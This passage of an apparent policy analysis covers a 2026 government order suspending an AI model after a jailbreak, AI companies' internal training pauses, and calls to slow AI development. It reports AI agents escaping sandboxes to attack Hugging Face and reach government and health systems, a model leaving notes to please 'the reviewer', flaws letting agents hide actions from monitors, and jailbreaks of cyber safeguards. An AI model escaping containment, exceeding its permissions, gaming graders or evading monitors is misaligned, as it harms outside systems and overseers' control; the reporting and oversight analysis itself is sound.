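The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that officials also suspected a China-linked group of using Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos and that Anthropic later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

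Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access when the two discussed the jailbreak and the controls. A source close to the company said Anthropic had cut off a telecommunications company's access soon after the government asked. If Chinese access was the main reason for the order, most of the public argument about the jailbreak did not address why the government acted.

### How dangerous the jailbreak was

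On the evening of the order, Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), in which it called the finding narrow and said the demonstration had turned up a few minor, already known flaws. It later tested other models on the same material. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. All eight models tested could write the same demonstration code, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models.

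These test results are much better evidence than a company's general assurance, because anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the tests. If the results are right, attackers gained almost nothing from what Amazon's researchers had demonstrated. But they don't show what a more determined attacker could have obtained by building on the same method. The results could also be a reason to tighten the safeguards on other models. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less capable Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine".

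The UK AI Security Institute's findings support the government's position more than Amazon's report does. According to SC Media, the institute tested the launch version of Fable 5 and needed only a few hours to get past the safeguards for single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two days, it could get the model to take several harmful steps in a row, but it did not manage a complete long attack. The institute warned that these results were interim and that the time it took did not show how Fable 5's safeguards compared with others.

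Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, was the outside expert who read Amazon's report. She has held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity and used to work at Microsoft (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic asked for her opinion, but she said it wasn't paying her (The Atlantic, quoted in Willison, 2026). She thought the model was doing ordinary defensive work. On Luta Security's website, she called the order misguided and wrote that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. She was only partly right, because Anthropic's next classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

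About 100 security specialists signed an open letter against the order, which they said had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* names several signatories who work for security companies. These signatories are well placed to judge how much losing Fable 5 would hurt defenders, though their companies may benefit from having it. The letter is weaker evidence about the jailbreak, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report.

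The NSA reportedly said that someone could remove the safeguards, but the public doesn't know whether it tested what an attacker would gain by doing so. The agency may have had its own reasons for alarm. Senator Mark Warner reportedly said the NSA's head had told him that Mythos 5 broke into nearly all of the agency's classified systems within hours during an authorised exercise. Thubron's *White House warms to Anthropic after replacing "weirdo" Dario Amodei in talks* describes this claim as unconfirmed. If it is true, even a small chance that the public could get the same abilities through Fable 5 would have been serious.

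Anthropic says the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Officials had reportedly told CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Voters therefore had to rely on Anthropic, which made Fable 5, to learn what the government's testers thought of it.

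Later events also make the June finding look less alarming. In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, according to the company's technical report. Customers can now openly use an ability much like the main one that Amazon's researchers had needed a jailbreak to reach. That doesn't prove the ability is harmless, since allowing it was also Anthropic's decision.

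### Ninety minutes to act, 18 days to review

Immediate danger can make it sensible to act before all the evidence is in, but no public evidence suggests that anyone was using the jailbreak in an attack, and Anthropic said it knew of no harmful result. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15, three days after the order. If they had met before the order, the officials could have seen the comparison with other models when deciding whether to disrupt hundreds of millions of users.

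The review was much slower than the order. Lutnick imposed the licence requirement "until further notice", so he had no deadline to justify or lift it. An order that expired after a week unless officials justified renewing it would have stopped the model just as quickly and given them a reason to test the jailbreak promptly.

Some of the hurry was avoidable. Trump had signed the executive order on voluntary testing a week before the launch, and officials later accused Anthropic of failing to honour it. Anthropic said it had spent the weeks before the launch testing the safeguards with the government and others. If the NSA already thought the model needed export controls, that should have been settled before the June 9 launch, because a delay then would not have cut off existing customers.

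### A control on foreigners used as a recall

Export controls restrict access by nationality, but the danger from a jailbreak depends on what the user does with it. As written, the order let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while barring a British engineer at Anthropic from working on the safeguards. Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California, told Reuters that the order was "not well thought-out" for much the same reason. The order took the model offline for everyone only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American. A company that checked passports could have kept the unrepaired model running for every American.

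The tool is better suited to the reported worry about China. But only organisations on a list could use Mythos, and the government had already got at least one of them removed from the list by asking.

The order also caused problems for Anthropic's customers, who often build its models into their own software. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* pointed out that a company could break the rules if its software automatically passed a foreign employee's request to a controlled model. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood "on very shaky legal ground". The government had relied on powers not designed for publicly available AI systems, and American courts have sometimes treated published code as protected speech. One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government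 over the loss of Fable 5.

### Accountability and motives

The decision was accountable in the sense that voters chose the president who approved it and can judge his party on it, whereas they have no say over Anthropic's board. But they can't judge a decision well without knowing the reasons for it. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. He didn't say what had been wrong with the model or what standard it now met. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the court review that agency actions normally face, so a company challenging one has to rely mainly on constitutional arguments.

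The lack of stated reasons is more serious under Brennan's competence principle. Officials asked the NSA for its view, which a reckless government would not have done, but nobody outside the government can tell whether they understood the answer.

Personal relations seem to have affected the talks too, although changing negotiators doesn't make a model safer. Thubron reports that the talks improved once another Anthropic founder, Tom Brown, replaced Amodei, whom an anonymous person familiar with the calls described as a "weirdo". An anonymous source told Axios that, if Anthropic couldn't make its models impossible to jailbreak, the solution might be a change of attitude that left everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy".

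An older dispute gave both sides reason for distrust. In February, Amodei refused to let the Pentagon use Anthropic's models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models. Anthropic sued, alleging retaliation. A federal judge blocked the wider ban in March, but in April an appeals court declined to pause the Pentagon's blacklisting, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump's MAGA Stooge Slithers Into Controversial New Job*. Sacks denied that the June order was connected to this dispute, though it could be read as revenge. Bessent had joined a meeting with Amodei in April that Axios' *Scoop* (2026) took as a sign of better relations, and a source in Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) called him "the more reasonable actor" compared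 with Hegseth. Anthropic risked government business to keep its limits, which counts against the idea that it cares only about money. But it had chosen those limits itself, and in June it objected to one that somebody else imposed. The government had wanted fewer restrictions on Anthropic's models in February and more in June. Each side may have cared about who controlled the models as well as how safe they were.

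### Whether the government was right

Anthropic had strong reasons to play the problem down. It had recently raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed to sell shares to the public, so a recall came at a very bad time. It had also said publicly that models of this class were too dangerous to release without safeguards. In the economists' model, a seller's claim that a product is ready for everyone is the least believable kind of advice.

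Amazon's warning deserved more trust because Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and would lose money if the company did badly. With a major investor raising the alarm, the NSA supporting it, and Anthropic denying it, an official could reasonably have sided against Anthropic. According to CyberScoop, the administration reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model within days, foreign adversaries could too. Officials could also lift the suspension if it proved mistaken, whereas an attack on a bank or a power grid would be irreversible.

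The main problem with this argument is that it would apply to almost any model. Experts can jailbreak all models to some degree, which is why Anthropic said the same standard would halt essentially every new release. The company overstated its point a little, because a government could limit recalls to models whose underlying abilities are exceptionally dangerous, and Fable 5 would be one of very few. But officials never announced such a rule. One reportedly said the administration was unlikely to restrict other companies in the same way, even though Jassy had warned about all of them.

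If Anthropic's tests were right, the order also did little to stop attackers, who could get the same help from Kimi K2.7, which the US government can't order offline. Defenders lost a tool that many of them valued. The longer-term harm could be larger, since American AI companies depend on customers abroad. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) quoted a Deutsche Bank strategist who thought a lasting restriction would be bad for US technology firms. Fortune reported renewed calls in Europe for AI systems that the US government could not switch off.

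On the public evidence, the order was a mistake, although the government was right not to take Anthropic's word. It could have demanded a fix within a few days while CAISI compared the jailbroken model with its rivals, and ordered a recall only if the model proved more dangerous than they were. This judgement would change if the NSA had evidence that the jailbreak gave access to abilities found only in Mythos.

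### What changed before the model returned

Officials had reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, but they settled for much less. Anthropic's new classifier targeted the technique in Amazon's report, and other jailbreaks remained possible. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. Earlier access could prevent another shutdown like the one in June, because testers could object before anyone depended on the model. These are still promises by one company, and Anthropic has asked for a law that would let the government block unsafe releases through a clear and transparent process.

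Officials still won't be able to check everything Anthropic tells them about a model. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the company's report. It added that this is common among AI companies and that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google in some respects.

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic began writing a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, and Anthropic published an early draft after Fable 5's return. The initial proposal had four criteria:

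- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little work it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first of these. With a shared scale, the two sides could have argued on June 12 about something more definite than whether a jailbreak was "narrow". But the scale wouldn't have settled what score justifies a recall, which depends on how much risk is acceptable. The companies drafting the scale all have products that a low threshold could take off the market.

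## AI companies' own decisions to pause or continue in 2026

In the months after the outside order against Fable 5, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their own work several times, although no government had told them to. Both were competing hard for customers, and Anthropic was preparing to go public, so they had reasons to keep going.

### Who decides inside a company

Researchers at an AI company test a model and describe its risks, but other people decide what to do about them. Under Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's experts write a report on the risks and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead.

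Anthropic's board usually learns of the decision afterwards, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the directors. The company needs their approval only when its case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that its models add little to the risk other companies already create. At least 200 employees see the full report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. These rules make it easier for a researcher to object to a release, but they don't give a researcher the power to stop it.

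Anthropic's founders have the most power. They jointly control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz's close reading of the document Anthropic published before its share sale. Together with the employees, the founders can also overrule the Trust.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about a model, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Paul Christiano, a longtime AI safety researcher, sits on OpenAI's board. Kornbluh reports that Christiano recently warned of a "meaningful" risk that AI could seize control within a year. He would have to persuade others before he could stop anything.

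Since the summer, OpenAI's technical staff have been able to pause work on a smaller scale themselves. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that alerts the safety, security and research teams when a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the work. This rule of stopping when in doubt is stricter than the one either company applies to releases.

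The same document announced OpenAI's biggest pause of the summer, but it has no named author and doesn't say who made the decision. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether researchers demanded the pause or executives proposed it.

### What the safety frameworks promise

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts models by what they can do. A model counts as "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a goal. A Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The second decision is a judgement about acceptable risk, and OpenAI gives no number for it.

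Anthropic's earlier, firmer policy committed it to reducing the risks of its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its rivals did, and to pausing if it couldn't. Anthropic dropped this commitment on February 24, 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

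The new policy requires a delay mainly when Anthropic has or is about to have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The requirement lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to follow its stricter recommendations when it is confident that other developers are doing the same, and says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

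Researchers make the same argument when they keep building because they think the world would be more dangerous without their company. The argument may be correct, but a policy based on it removes a company's duty to pause when commercial pressure is strongest. If two equally advanced companies both had this policy, neither would have to pause, even if both thought their models were dangerous.

A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts if the pace of AI progress has at least doubled, plausibly because of automated research, and the speedup seems likely to lead to further acceleration. METR's October estimate, about twice the earlier pace, is close to that threshold, and Anthropic decides whether progress has crossed it. If it has, the company must also get an outside review of any heavily redacted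 risk report.

In the economists' model, a ceiling protected the public because the researcher couldn't move it, but a company can move its own. Anthropic's chief executive and scaling officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company revised the policy four more times between February and July 8. It publishes each change, so the public can see when a promise gets weaker. But California's SB 53 requires a large company to follow its own framework, so when the company weakens a promise, the state has less to enforce.

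### OpenAI's pauses

The two companies made six main decisions to stop or delay work between July and October.

| Decision | Trigger | Who found the problem | How long it lasted | What ended it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI pauses some training | Attack on Hugging Face; signs of a new model's hacking ability | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Two weeks | Better isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI holds back its largest training run | The same | The same | Until August 28 | New safety and security requirements |
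| OpenAI stops training its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet | OpenAI | 11 days | Repairs after break-out tests |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Behaviour in internal tests | OpenAI | Still held back on November 18 | Nothing yet |
| Anthropic halts outside cyber evaluations | Claude models got into real systems during tests | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure; UK AI Security Institute | Over by August 31 | New rules for testers |
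| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training | The same | The same | Several weeks, and longer for some of it | A new monitoring system |

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI discovered on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its later technical report. OpenAI shut down a service used for training the same day (Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*).

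A second concern arose on August 7, when OpenAI decided that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the attack, might be Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI delayed the model's release and voluntarily told the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The company's largest planned run was still on hold, while some smaller work continued. OpenAI admitted that before July it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, leaving out some training runs in which models used tools. Its new monitoring system covers all such training for models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already released.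 The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers.

The largest run restarted on August 28, once the new requirements were in place. Four days later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release. Part of the evidence came from a test, based on the July attack, that gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its normal safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

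That is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the test, chose the standard and judged the result. A model that behaves well in a copy of a past incident may still behave badly in a new situation.

On September 20, a research model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. The Associated Press linked the pause to a different event, a disclosure that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

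During the 11-day pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents escaped sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to confine a model, and reached the internet. OpenAI said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training resumed on October 1, after repairs. OpenAI announced this on October 23.

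The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra was different because the model had caused no known harm to outsiders. Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved a public release planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. OpenAI had praised the earlier Astra for doing so a few weeks before, so its staff evidently did not assume that the next version would too.

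On November 18, OpenAI still cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it was holding back. It had continued to release other models. Its *Safety* page lists a safety report for GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26 and the launch of GPT-6 Cyber, a security model, on November 5. The page also lists Control Room, a system for stopping AI work. OpenAI says Control Room can cut off a model's further output within 35 seconds of an order to stop (IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*).

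### Anthropic's pauses

After OpenAI disclosed the July attack, Anthropic began looking for similar incidents in its own records. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Anthropic's findings and response. On July 30, the company reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases. An outside tester had mistakenly left its environment connected to the internet, and the models were running without their usual safeguards so the tester could measure their abilities. The evaluations went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency, so Anthropic may have missed one of the break-ins for about three months. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own tests.

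Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly halted its own evaluations. Both had resumed by August 31, after testers agreed to new rules. Testers must now keep the test environment offline by default, have the model try to escape it under supervision before the real test begins, and monitor each run in real time.

Anthropic also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks while it built a system to detect escape attempts. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, though some environments still needed human review. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) points out that the company disclosed these slowdowns only afterwards.

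Anthropic had already made some decisions that set back its own work before any of these incidents became public. In February, staff noticed that an early Mythos model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even when the task didn't mention one. They took this as a sign that the model was learning to please its graders instead of doing the work, and discarded three days of training. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

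An experiment suggests that the April freeze addressed a real danger. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could cheat. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other companies' systems, while Anthropic's public models did nothing as bad.

But the researchers who ran these checks also made mistakes. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about an environment as false alarms and left it in use too long. In September, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release tests "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

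### What a politician could not have decided

The February decision illustrates why some choices belong with researchers. A legislator who saw a model address a comment to "the reviewer" would probably have ignored it, and no law could have listed it in advance as a reason to stop. The people who noticed it had to know what the model's tasks had looked like and act within days.

The pauses also cost money. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research. Experts told Fortune (2026) in early August that the computing power used to investigate the July attack had probably cost $4 million to $15 million, a small sum for a frontier company. Delaying the largest training run and GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost much more, since a rival could use the time to catch up.

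In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner called the August pause a positive sign. She argued that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, but don't need to slow down by a fixed amount. Axios added that nothing guarantees they will take that time. It also listed several people who had recently left OpenAI, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. They may have had ordinary reasons for leaving, but their absence weakens a company that relies on its own staff to say when a model isn't ready.

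### Pauses that came after the failures

OpenAI could have built better monitoring before July. When it replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through its new system, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This result overstates how well the system works, because engineers find it easier to catch an incident they have already studied. But OpenAI built most of the system within weeks once it had a reason to. It had given the work lower priority when the possible victims were strangers and nothing had yet gone wrong.

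The August repairs were also incomplete, and the September model reached the internet 23 days after the largest run restarted. OpenAI's monitoring worked much better than in July, but its containment failed again. An outside body that had to approve the restart might have asked for the break-out tests in August, though it might equally have missed the same flaw.

Outsiders found several of the problems first. Hugging Face disclosed the attack against it before OpenAI knew its own agents were involved, and a government institute reported one of the Claude incidents. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, reviewed OpenAI's internal safeguards and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not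 verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI was slow to tell some of the people affected. It learned in August that one of its agents had gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but didn't tell the government until September 10, at least ten days later. In the meantime, it published its case for releasing Astra. In early September, evidence also emerged that a different group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed it, according to Fortune (2026). By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

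A company may have good reasons to wait a little, since it needs to confirm what happened and announcing a flaw before fixing it can help attackers. But these reasons justify delaying a public announcement much more than they justify delaying notice to the victim, who may need to secure a system or warn its users. OpenAI was also judging how urgent it was to reveal its own failure. A legal deadline for telling those affected would take that judgement away from the company without requiring a politician to understand the model.

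The companies were good at deciding what to repair, and their staff knew things that no official could have known. They were much less reliable at deciding when the danger justified stopping and who else needed to know. Pauses of two weeks, 11 days and "several weeks" may all have been long enough, but nobody outside the companies could check this at the time, because both companies announced their main training pauses afterwards.

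OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is the best counterexample, because the company made it before any harm occurred and against its commercial interest. More decisions like it would strengthen the case for leaving releases to companies, but one is too few to rely on, especially since OpenAI made it while its earlier failures were in the news.

### Selling shares in a dangerous technology

Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft of its share-sale document, known as an S-1, to the US financial regulator on June 1, so it was preparing the sale throughout the summer's incidents. The S-1 became public on October 26. Kornbluh reports that Anthropic had gone public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion by the end of November. In *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), Axios expected OpenAI to publish its own filing within months.

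Anthropic's S-1 filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX, which also sold shares this year (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also wrote that its models had become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they were aligned "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

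Another passage, which Kornbluh quotes, warns that the company "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". Anthropic also told investors that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and can't guarantee that those calls are right.

Companies list as many risks as they can think of in these documents, because investors may sue over one that was missing. Anthropic's warning about extinction therefore shows only that its lawyers thought the possibility real enough to mention, not how likely its executives think it is. Mowshowitz, by contrast, complains that the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, because Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal business. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while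 admitting that capability could outpace safety.

Long contracts for computing power make delay expensive. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI business, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, and at least $110 billion with Amazon (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*). It has to pay for much of its computing capacity even if that capacity goes unused, while its income depends mostly on how much customers use its models. If a long pause left it with a weaker model than its rivals, it could lose customers and still owe the same amount for computing.

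Anthropic could easily have afforded a pause of only a few weeks, since it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. About $72 billion of its $80.7 billion loss for the first half of the year came from accounting changes as the company's value rose, not from money it had spent, so the loss gave it little reason to hurry. A company that pauses training can also use some of the spare computing power to serve customers or to test safeguards.

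Selling shares could even encourage caution, since a serious incident just before the sale could have reduced the price. But this mainly gives a company a reason to prevent incidents that people will notice soon. It does little about a danger that might appear years later, and it gives the company more to lose by disclosing a hidden incident.

Anthropic has some protection from impatient shareholders. It is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' interests against responsible development of AI, and its founders can outvote other shareholders. Neither arrangement protects the public from a mistake by the founders, who also own a lot of stock. Kornbluh reports that the sale made hundreds of employees worth more than $100 million each. As a result, many of the people assessing the models now have a large financial stake in releasing them.

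Anthropic also warned in the filing that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for any insurer, and perhaps for the whole insurance industry, to cover. Its shareholders can lose no more than they invested, and the company can't pay out more than it has. Victims would bear any loss beyond that. So even if Anthropic's executives predicted every risk correctly and thought only of the company's long-term value, they would accept more risk than the public should want them to.

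Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic is telling investors in the filing that its main plan is to have AI improve AI, that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this, and that it won't slow down alone. A company that thinks this way has little reason to pause for long unless its rivals do too.

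## The call for slower AI development and the White House's answer

An AI company that won't slow down alone can still ask the government to slow every company down. In 2026, more than a thousand AI company employees and several chief executives asked for something close to this, and President Trump refused. People who think AI's builders are too reckless to regulate themselves would have expected the builders to oppose a slowdown and the government to push for one.

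### The open letter

On July 28, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the signature list made that day, lists 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Fortune (2026) reported that the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

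The signatories worried that using AI to automate AI research might accelerate progress until nobody could understand or control the resulting systems, and that society might then need more time. But competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they argued, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone at once. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reprints their argument.

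The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the letter didn't call for a pause. Someone who thought AI was advancing at a sensible speed could have signed it to keep the option of slowing down later. The letter was also less of a rebellion than it looked. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording and that he had already discussed the "need" to slow development with White House officials. Many of the employees who supported California's SB 1047 had gone against their employers, which made their support more credible than a signature on this letter.

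### Amodei's essay

On September 12, Amodei (2026) made a stronger demand in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents that behaved just as badly could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

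His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators continuous access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China's.

The second step needs the government's help because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Amodei suggested that the government could issue waivers, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). He described four levels of agreement for the third step, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, which he thought unlikely.

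Amodei said a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when others first proposed one, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He now thought companies could greatly reduce the risk if they spent an extra year or two on alignment.

Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to give evaluators the same access, while Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that Amodei was right (Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026)) but did not commit xAI to anything. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

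Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was the main exception. He implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Letting each company stop when its own model isn't ready could work for flaws it finds in its own tests, but it doesn't address the letter's concern that competition makes companies reluctant to stop.

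### Trump's reply and the White House accord

Two days after the essay, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing bad, or potentially bad, things. He called the campaign against AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China (Associated Press, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’*, 2026). In other posts, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said Trump meant "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years", according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*.

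Johnson's version is easier to defend than Trump's, but it doesn't refute the warnings. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Someone who accepted that figure could still be nearly 90% confident that AI would not kill everyone in that time.

Trump also argued that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies, as The Daily Beast's *Trump Launches Jaw-Dropping AI Conspiracy Theory Self-Own* reported. The June order against Fable 5 partly supports this, since it took a model offline within hours. But the export controls behind that order would be a poor way to make an American company spend longer testing a model that its American staff were using. Any safeguard that consists of Trump's judgement would also end when he leaves office.

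On September 29, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories for the companies were Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Each company agreed to:

- monitor its models during training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking other systems;
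- have an internal team check that this monitoring works;
- have an outside auditor or evaluator check it too;
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of all three.

The one-page accord is voluntary, and Trump himself called it "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). It does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method (Business Standard's *US AI accord*), and it does not limit the pace of development. It says "it may make sense" to turn the steps into law later, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Zuckerberg praised the accord, which makes each company responsible for its own technology, much as he had wanted. Amodei got wider acceptance of outside evaluators but no agreement on the pace of development.

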